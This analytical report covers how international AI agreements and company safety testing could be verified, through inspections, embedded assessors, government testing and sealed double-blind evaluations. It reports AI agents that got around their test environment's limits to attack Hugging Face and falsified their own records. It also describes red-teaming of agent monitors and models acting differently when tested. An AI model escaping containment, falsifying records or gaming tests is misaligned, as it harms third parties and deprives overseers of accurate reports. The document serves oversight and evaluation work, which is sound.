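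Choussat and Khoja suggest that if a state refuses to admit inspectors or later expels them, its rival could restrict its chip supply or sabotage its training runs. Either response might slow the state down, but it wouldn't reveal what the state was doing. Inspectors who had spent a year inside the state's companies would also know where sabotage would do the most damage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this kind of knowledge makes inspections too dangerous to accept.

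### Access in place of technology

Before the whole-lab proposal, Scher and Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that giving inspectors greater access can often replace equipment that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could count chips in person instead of relying on chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer shows roughly how far the chip is from the server. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version of this technology was at least two years away.

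A chip might reveal only its approximate location, while an inspector sees the building, its equipment and its staff. States that can't wait for the chip technology therefore have to reveal more.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that giving foreign inspectors broad access is politically difficult. They assume a worldwide commitment comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. The opposing view is that states will refuse any inspection that exposes important secrets, as Britain did between the world wars.

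The disagreement is partly about how frightened governments will become. In the earlier invented example, a state would have lost 1.6 by accepting intrusive inspections, and it refused them because it valued the agreement at only 1. It would have accepted if it had valued the agreement at 2. Choussat and Khoja expect the spread of advanced AI to cause mass unemployment and put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach, which could make an agreement seem far more valuable. They may be right, but a crisis could also make governments less willing to give up any advantage they have.

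Even MIRI's draft treaty allows for less physical access by foreign inspectors, and more automated monitoring, at sites that are sensitive for national security. This helps protect secrets, but those sites would also be good places to hide a forbidden project.

The draft also requires the owner to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't establish what it is doing, and inspectors check that the chips stay off. This needs no new technology, and an inspector who watches an idle machine learns very little about the work it used to do. A regime could let A choose whether to open each hall to inspectors or shut it down, so that A could keep its most sensitive secrets by giving up some computing power.

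### Who sees what under MIRI's draft treaty

The draft is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, oversees a technical body that coordinates the monitoring.

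Before a training run that needs approval, the developer must submit all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but the technical body can demand copies of the model during and after training.

The draft contains several protections for secrets. The technical body's staff view the data under supervision, with a record of who looked at what. States can't use models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. However, another clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", unfiltered. If a copy of a model counts as information, this clause contradicts the rule on access to models. Negotiators would have to resolve the contradiction, because such a copy contains the model's weights.

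The IAEA, by contrast, restricts who may see commercial details. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on doing their own analysis. That seems realistic, because neither is likely to rely on another body's findings for its security.

Other countries would bear part of the burden. A French developer, for instance, would have to submit code and data that both superpowers could study, but France would have no right to see theirs. Either superpower could learn methods it lacked, and the one that was behind would probably learn more.

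Runs that need approval may use only techniques on an approved list, which limits this loss because an honest developer's code should contain no secret methods. The developer's training data could still be valuable, and a developer who wanted to add a secret technique to the list would presumably have to disclose it.

The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The inspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the chemical weapons treaty. Both the inspected country and the one that requested the inspection must approve the team. The team passes on only information relevant to the agreement.

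But the executive council must approve each of these inspections unanimously, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would have to check on each other mainly through whistleblowers, their own spies and permanent monitoring of declared sites.

### Other rules on inspectors and findings

States could instead choose inspectors or share findings in ways that give rivals less information. The table compares MIRI's rule with three alternatives. States could also combine these alternatives.

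| Rule | Who could gain a capability they lacked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China receive all information | Either power, especially the one that is behind | Other countries expose their secrets and see little in return |
| An international body keeps the raw data and reports only on compliance | The body's staff, their later employers, and states that recruit or hack them | States must accept a verdict without seeing the evidence |
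| States choose inspectors by nationality or security clearance | The countries that supply the inspectors | Few qualified people are acceptable to both sides |
| An international body certifies national regulators, which inspect their own companies | The home government, including its armed forces and intelligence services | The government can cheat with its regulator's help |

An international body that kept raw inspection data to itself would protect the inspected country from another country's analysts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a treaty body that could inspect sites in every member state, and cites Belfield's proposal for a non-proliferation treaty covering advanced AI chips. But such a body might hold the secrets of many countries' AI companies in one place, which would make it a more attractive target than any single company. A state with no AI industry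 could learn a frontier developer's methods by recruiting one member of the body's staff.

B would also want evidence before it punished A. The body could release the raw data only if it found a violation, which would protect the secrets of states that complied. But B would then have a reason to push for a finding against A just to get the data, and a mistaken finding would expose an innocent state's secrets.

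Another option is to exclude the citizens of both rivals, as the chemical weapons treaty does for challenge inspections. This would be difficult for AI because so much of the expertise is in two countries. Scher and colleagues based their estimate of 5,000 researchers on contributor lists published by six companies, three American and three Chinese. Many of those contributors may be citizens of other countries, but China might not see a Canadian who had worked at OpenAI for five years as neutral.

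Neutral countries may also have AI ambitions. An inspector from a country with plenty of chips but little experience of frontier training could bring home the training knowledge that country lacks. The country might gain more than either superpower, because it would start from further behind.

Background checks for security clearances may reveal that an inspector has debts or hidden ties to a third country, but they don't address the risk from an inspector who openly works for B and whose job is to tell B what happens at A's sites. The two governments are also unlikely to trust each other's clearances. If each government vetted the other's inspectors instead, it could reject the most capable ones.

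The last alternative keeps foreign inspectors out of the laboratories. An international body would check whether each country's regulator had the legal powers, staff and procedures to enforce the agreed rules, and the regulator would inspect the companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits national aviation authorities instead of individual airlines. Auditors could examine a sample of the regulator's cases with the technical details removed, so B would learn little about A's methods. A's own government would learn much more, and its armed forces might get access to abilities that a company had chosen not to offer them.

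*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and let companies choose among them. The United States and China wouldn't have to agree on technical standards, because each could license only the regulators that met its own goals. If both licensed the same regulator, companies could avoid duplicate inspections. But that regulator would see both countries' secrets and could pass them from one to the other.

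Certification works best when a government wants its companies to obey the rules. It is much weaker when government A may itself be cheating, because A's regulator answers to A. Government B could ask to observe a random sample of the regulator's inspections, but this wouldn't help much. If the regulator covered up a violation at one of 100 sites and B's observers visited five, they would have only a 5% chance of visiting that site, and the regulator could still steer them away from the evidence there.

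## Assessors and government testers inside AI companies

Outside testers usually work remotely, using an account from the developer to question a model that is almost ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught one of 2026's most serious AI incidents. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Hundreds of them got around the limits of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models involved was unreleased, and the agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which nobody outside the company could have examined.

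In an embedded assessment, the assessors work inside the company, usually in its offices, and can use internal systems, read documents and question staff. They see less than inspectors would under whole-lab inspection. Because the company invites them, it has a large say in the terms.

### What assessors could see and publish

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways to get past part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the non-profit research institute GovAI, describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, at least one of which would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Anthropic acted quickly on some of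 the serious findings, but METR's public account describes no procedure for handling a refusal to act.

The results went into METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish. It removed some supporting details without marking every omission, but said it had marked any that were important to its conclusions.

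After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI planned a two-day visit but asked the team back twice, partly because the team's draft reports had pointed out gaps in the data. In six days on site, the team received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. On the last visit, it discovered that a term it had thought referred to a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent.

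The team couldn't question the model involved or look at OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded its own response to the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

By mid-September the heads of both companies had promised more access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged ongoing access for an outside team, with desks, company laptops and the permissions of an internal risk team. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent assessors "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had such access, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's other assessors have less access and more limited rights to publish.

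OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

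| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks; part of the monitoring system | No company approval needed; METR left out some details |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Three people for six days; transcripts, but not the model involved | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October | Six people; similar to employees | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
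| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November | Six people for four months; selected models, records and staff | OpenAI may request removal of confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request removal of non-public details |

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work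 and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says it and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors, but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it.

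### Safeguards against leaks

Charnock, whose other paper defined the three access levels, AL1 to AL3, draws on banking, nuclear power and other industries for ways to protect secrets during an embedded assessment. The table lists the main safeguards Charnock and colleagues discuss, with a weakness of each.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: access only to what the task requires | Assessors read unrelated secrets | They may be unable to follow up a surprise |
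| Company-managed devices | Files leave on an assessor's laptop, or hackers get in through it | Assessors can still remember what they read |
| Supervised, separate rooms | Assessors overhear or glimpse other work | Staff may speak less freely |
| Activity logs and fast removal of access | Someone misuses an assessor's account | Legitimate tests can look like attacks |
| Screening of outgoing notes | Secrets leave in written form | The company may see findings early and press for changes |
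| Vetting | The company admits a spy or someone open to pressure | Checks take time and can miss people |
| Cooling-off period before joining a competitor | Know-how reaches a rival | Fewer people want the job |

How much access least privilege allows depends on who decides what the task requires. Charnock and colleagues would give assessors the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would also grant any other request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. OpenAI decides which of Transluce's requests to grant, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI could still protect a secret by refusing, but readers could judge whether the refusal weakened the assessment.

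Supervised rooms are common in other fields. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable office, and inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them. Visitors hand over their phones at American facilities that hold intelligence secrets. An AI company can easily copy these rules, but assessors who test its monitoring need more than read-only access.

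That kind of testing also makes activity logs less useful, because assessors deliberately set off alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling assessors' traffic so that security staff can filter out the false alerts. But if staff ignore every alert with that label, a thief who takes over an assessor's account could go unnoticed. It would be safer for assessors to tell a few security staff in advance which tests they plan to run, and for those staff to investigate any other alerts.

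For outgoing notes, the paper points to research centres that hold medical records, where staff check results before researchers can take them away. In American patent cases, experts may read a company's source code on a secure computer but can't take a copy. An AI company that screens an assessor's notes has a much stronger interest in the conclusions than a medical archive usually does. An outside lawyer could do the screening instead, or a neutral party could hold the notes until both sides agree on what to release.

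Some American bank examiners must wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. If AI assessors had to wait as long before joining a competing company, most of the technical secrets they knew would be out of date. If a company's rivals are six months behind and keep improving at the same pace, they will catch up with everything the assessor knew well before the year ends. Knowledge of the company's security habits may stay useful for longer.

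Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor under strict rules could in some ways be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. If a company has 1,000 technical staff and one in ten leave each year, 100 people who know its secrets enter the job market annually, compared with at most a handful of assessors. But assessors may see an unusually broad range of the company's work, and may later assess its rivals.

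Cooling-off rules can also protect the findings, since an assessor who hopes for a job at the company may go easy on it. OpenAI's protocols cover cooling-off periods and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from assessments of that company, and shares sensitive information with as few of its staff as practical.

How long assessors stay affects security and independence. Charnock and colleagues recommend a permanent presence, like that of the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Assessors who stay can check whether repairs work, and the company doesn't have to vet a new team each time. But they also learn more secrets and may become too friendly with the people they assess. The researchers also suggest that the assessors' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings from time to time. This would help keep friendliness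 from influencing the findings, but more people would see the evidence.

### Why working on site can be safer

Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can show more to assessors who come to its offices. Remote assessors need passwords or digital keys that work over the internet, so the safety of the company's secrets depends partly on the assessors' own security. When assessors work on site, the keys and data can stay on the company's machines.

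Two attacks on METR illustrate the problem. METR (2026) reported that in March hackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. A researcher had put the key on a personal server, where a fault in an app had switched off the password check. The thieves used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its normal work also uses huge amounts of computing.

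In May, other attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website left a database of unpublished results accessible, and METR had accidentally included some output from sensitive models in it. An independent researcher reported the bug. METR found no sign that attackers had obtained sensitive data in either case, and has since hired a head of security.

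METR is one of the most experienced assessors, and it holds keys to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. Smaller organisations may have weaker defences. Working on site wouldn't have prevented either attack, but there would have been much less to steal if METR had kept all its sensitive work inside the AI companies.

The main objection to on-site work is that assessors may overhear conversations or see a screen or whiteboard unrelated to their task. Employees may also tell them things they would never put in writing. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site work creates a greater risk to trade secrets for these reasons. But such exposure is also part of the reason to work on site, since a casual remark may reveal that staff don't follow a written safety procedure.

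A rough calculation with invented figures shows when the benefit of on-site work outweighs the risk. Suppose hackers have a 10% chance of breaking into an assessor's systems and causing a loss of 20, for an expected loss of 2. Working on site cuts that chance to 1% but adds a 2% chance that an assessor passes on an overheard secret worth 50. The expected loss falls to 1.2 (0.2 plus 1), so on-site work is safer. With an inspector from a rival state, the chance of passing on the secret might be 50%, which would raise the expected loss to 25.2. The example suggests that the argument for on-site work applies to assessors the company trusts but not to foreign inspectors.

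### When security becomes a reason to hide findings

Every agreement that OpenAI or Anthropic has described lets the company remove some information before publication. Amodei would limit removals to details that are sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else. His pledge, like OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, rules out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

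That distinction does not hold when a finding is both unfavourable and sensitive. If an assessor discovers that a company's monitoring misses a certain kind of behaviour, publishing the details would embarrass the company and help anyone who wanted to exploit the gap. The company therefore has a good security reason to remove details it would want to hide anyway.

The best remedy is to delay publishing such details instead of deleting them. Once the company has fixed the flaw, an attacker gains little from reading about it, while the public still learns that the company had missed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The agreement needs a firm deadline, or the company could postpone a report indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed. If a flaw takes longer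 to fix than any reasonable deadline allows, the assessor could publish the conclusion on time and the details later.

METR's work at OpenAI suggests that an assessor can publish unfavorable findings even when the company has broad redaction rights. OpenAI could have removed almost anything, but METR still reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had found ways to falsify parts of their own records. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased others and marked where it had done so. In October METR also published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported gaps in the company's monitoring.

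Assessors also face a less visible pressure, because they need companies to give them access again. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell what a blunter report would have looked like. Better redaction rules wouldn't solve this problem, because it exists wherever companies can choose whether to let an assessor back in.

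Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings and leave only a notice that the assessment took place. More companies might then agree to take part, but the published record would be misleading. If four of ten assessments went badly and the companies blocked three of those four, the public would see seven reports with one bad result, a failure rate of 14% instead of 40%. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with the assessor in control of the text and free to say whether redactions affected the conclusions.

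Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule could have kept much of METR's investigation secret, because an internal model took part in the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders also know the least about internal models.

OpenAI's safeguard is that Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to it directly. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the committee can supposedly stop a model's release. If it has that power, secret findings can still lead to action, but the public would have to trust the committee to act on evidence the public can't see.

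Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This prevents rumours from appearing as findings, but it can also let OpenAI keep an employee's accurate account from being published. Apollo Research may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

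### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about communication with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

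Korbak said the company's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to NPR, he was the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring AI systems can still be monitored, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

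Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since the evidence would include the information OpenAI considers sensitive. Both accounts may also be partly right, because someone can break a rule on handling information while doing an assigned job in good faith.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) commits the company to protecting employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and OpenAI says employees have the right to report to government agencies. But METR is a private organisation, and an employee who answers its questions isn't necessarily raising a concern. Anyone whose job is to help an assessor therefore needs written rules on what to share, and someone to ask when unsure.

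The November agreements set clearer limits. Employees on an approved list can talk to Apollo Research, but if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This protects employees from breaking a rule by accident, but the company also learns who wanted to talk. An employee who had seen the dismissals a month earlier might decide to say nothing. OpenAI notes that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

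The researchers said they feared that accounts of the dismissals heard inside and outside the company had discouraged staff from speaking openly about safety. Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements preserve employees' and assessors' legal rights to report wrongdoing. A confidential route to the board's safety committee would also let employees raise a worry without first deciding whether it amounts to wrongdoing.

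### Governments as testers

All embedded assessments so far have been voluntary. An AI company can end an assessment or decline to renew it, whereas American law requires inspectors at nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Some rules require outside scrutiny of AI companies, though not embedded assessors. The European Union's code of practice calls for independent evaluators, and a 2026 Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to arrange a yearly independent audit.

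In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could test leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that one has emerged anyway. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that saw this may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test.

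In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. In December they agreed on dates for its commitments, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and should aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

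The published deadlines don't define what an auditor must be allowed to see. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way to meet the accord. Narrow, temporary access might therefore count. The word "hire" also suggests payment, which METR and Transluce refused at OpenAI to protect their independence. An auditor that depends on the company for income has more reason to accept security as an excuse for removing a finding.

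Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

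Government evaluators with a legal right to enter wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. They could also compel a company to show them what it would hide from METR. But a company that doubts a private assessor's security or motives can choose another, which it couldn't do with the government.

### When the tester might want to use the model

A government may want its spies and armed forces to use a model's ability to break into computers, whereas an independent assessor has little use for that ability except to report on it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the American task force that agreed the December deadlines, and Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's head of research in 2025, is one of its vice chairs. No published evidence suggests that the task force has used safety tests to obtain capabilities for spies or the armed forces.

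The conflict is sharpest when a model being tested finds something useful, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software. A safety agency would want the software's maker to fix the flaw, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. In the United States, several agencies, including intelligence agencies, decide together whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The company whose model found the flaw doesn't take part. Early access makes the problem worse, because for up to 30 days the government could have a hacking tool that the people defending most computers don't.

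Government testers also need versions of a model without safeguards, which would be the most useful ones for a military or intelligence operation. An agency's own plans could also influence its judgment of a model. An agency that hopes to use a capability may hesitate to call the model too dangerous to build, or may call it too dangerous for everyone except the government.

Companies will share less with government testers if they suspect them of passing capabilities to intelligence agencies. If America's safety testers did this, China would have little reason to believe that American inspectors in its data centres would behave differently. Reports of similar spying damaged UNSCOM's reputation in Iraq.

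As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether the framework stops testers from using a model for other purposes or passing results to other agencies. The SAFE AI Act would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, outside the Pentagon and the intelligence services. That would help, but evaluators could still share what they learned unless the law prevented it.

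Several rules could separate safety testing of a model from government use of it. The law could limit test access to safety purposes and require an agency that wants to use a model to buy access under a separate contract, on terms the company can negotiate. Testers could be permanent staff of the safety agency instead of on loan from intelligence services, and could face a cooling-off period before joining an intelligence service. The safety agency could be required to report software flaws to the makers by default. A court, an inspector general or someone else outside the agency would have to enforce these rules, because an agency that breaks them in secret won't report itself.

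If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can enforce some limits itself. Checking what the model attacks would work better than just capping the number of questions, because honest testing can also use a great deal of computing. METR, for example, used $400,000 of free credits in its Hugging Face investigation. A test needs only copies of computer systems that the testers have built, so a log that shows the model breaking into a real foreign network would be strong evidence of misuse.

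But such logs would also show the company every question the testers asked. Some questions may contain classified facts about nuclear or biological weapons, which a government has good reason to keep from an AI company and anyone who might break into its servers. Government testers, like the company, may therefore have secrets to protect.

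## Testing a model without seeing its contents

Government testers can keep their questions secret from an AI company, and the company can keep its model secret from them, if the test runs on a machine that neither side can read. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the aim of protecting both secrets "mutual privacy".

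Independent assessors have reason to hide their questions too, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

### How a sealed test works

The most developed method is confidential computing, which runs programs in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator can't read. Each time the area starts up, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything the area keeps in memory, so someone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

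The manufacturer also builds a permanent secret into the chip. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes that layer's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs the list of hashes with a key derived from the permanent secret. The signed list is called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

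Trask and colleagues use these features to let two organisations share a machine without trusting each other. If both sides also commit to their files in advance, a test could go like this:

1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The inspector prepares the questions and the code that scores the answers. Each gives the other a hash of its secret files, so neither can swap them later without the other noticing.
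2. One side starts the protected machine, perhaps at a cloud provider. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request an attestation and compare its hashes with the ones they expect. Each request includes a new random number that the signed reply must repeat, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as current.
4. Each side sends its files through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
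5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code, some of which may be blacked out.
6. The machine runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and erases the rest.

The inspector's hash in the first step can reveal which questions the inspector is using if they come from a known set. A company that suspects a particular set can hash it and see whether the two hashes match. The inspector can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

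Blacked-out code is a bigger problem, because it could copy the other side's secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore have the machine check that the hidden passages call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, none of which can send data over a network. This protects the questions, but a few hidden lines could still distort the results, for example by detecting questions about weapons and returning a stock refusal.

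According to Trask and colleagues, the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. That assumes the chip has no flaw that the operator could exploit alone. The table lists what each part of the system could do if it were faulty or controlled by someone dishonest.

| Part of the system | Possible harm | What the two sides can check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip and its secret keys | Exposes both sides' files or signs a false attestation | Very little; they rely on the manufacturer |
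| The chip's built-in software | The same | Its version, but not its source code |
| Operating system and testing tools | Sends files out of the machine | Everything, if they can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash |
| The company's code | Leaks the questions or makes the model look safer | The visible passages, and which functions the hidden ones call |
| The inspector's code | Leaks the weights | The same |
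| The result | Carries secrets out | Its agreed form and length |

### Trials with stand-ins and real secrets

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such tests, tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that neither organisation risked real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, for the institute's confidential tests.

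The test ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The system was set up to hide the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, but it showed the model's full design. Only the researcher who started the test received the result. Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, only 71 seconds of which was machine time.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this trial didn't reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced trials that did use real secrets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with unreleased questions from the benchmark developer MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm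 and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state that the testers couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. According to OpenMined, Google couldn't see the answers either. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers.

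Trask and colleagues disclose several gaps in the Gemini trials. Google's code for running the model relied on proprietary functions, so AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation, so AVERI had to place a lot of trust in the company it was hiding its questions from. Partners may accept that, but a rival state is unlikely to.

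Readers can also estimate the model's maximum size from the published description of the trial. The machine had one AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model fitted in that memory at two bytes per weight, it had at most 40 billion weights. Companies often keep such figures secret, so an agreement on sealed testing should also cover what the parties may publish about the machine.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that the method from the 2024 trial could already work at scale. That seems too optimistic, because the largest models need many chips working together, and the team that ran the trial warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal how a model works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those organisations have put in place.

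The same method can be used to examine documents. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a scheme in which an open-source language model inside protected hardware runs commands on private data, using only commands that both sides have agreed on. Inspectors of a whole lab could use such a model to read documents and release only agreed findings. But the inspected party chooses which documents to load, and could plant text in them that misleads the model.

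### Seeing inside through a glass box

A model can still recognise a sealed test as a test and behave unusually well. For this reason, Apollo Research wants assessors to read a model's activations. The 2026 paper *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "de facto glass-box" design that would let them do so without being given the model.

In this design, the model runs in protected hardware. The assessor's program requests signals from inside the model through a standard interface that doesn't reveal the weights. Separate controls govern what may leave the machine, which limits how much of the model an assessor could extract.

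A basic result from information theory shows why limiting the output helps. If $W$ is the model's weights, $Y$ is everything that leaves the machine, and $Y$ contains at most $B$ bits, then

$$I(W;Y)\le B$$

The left-hand side is how much information about the weights the output can carry. The limit holds whatever program the assessor runs, as long as no information escapes in other ways, such as through the timing of replies.

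Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte activations per word fragment. That is 2 megabytes per fragment. The activations for a million fragments would take up 2 terabytes, as much as the weights of a trillion-weight model, so an output limit high enough to release them all would offer little protection. If the assessor's program instead analysed the activations inside the machine and released one four-byte score for each of 10,000 questions, the output would total 40 kilobytes.

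The scores hold far too little data to contain a copy of the weights, but enough for about 13 pages of notes, so a dishonest assessor could hide a description of the model's design in them. The company would therefore still have to review the assessor's code, and an assessor who wanted to follow up a surprising result would need approval for each new program.

The paper describes the protected hardware as ready for production, but the interface is only a design and has yet to be built and tested. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested part of its own similar design on GLM-5.1, an openly available Chinese model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that protection made the examination 33–38% slower. In ordinary use, protection slows a model by only about 5–7%.

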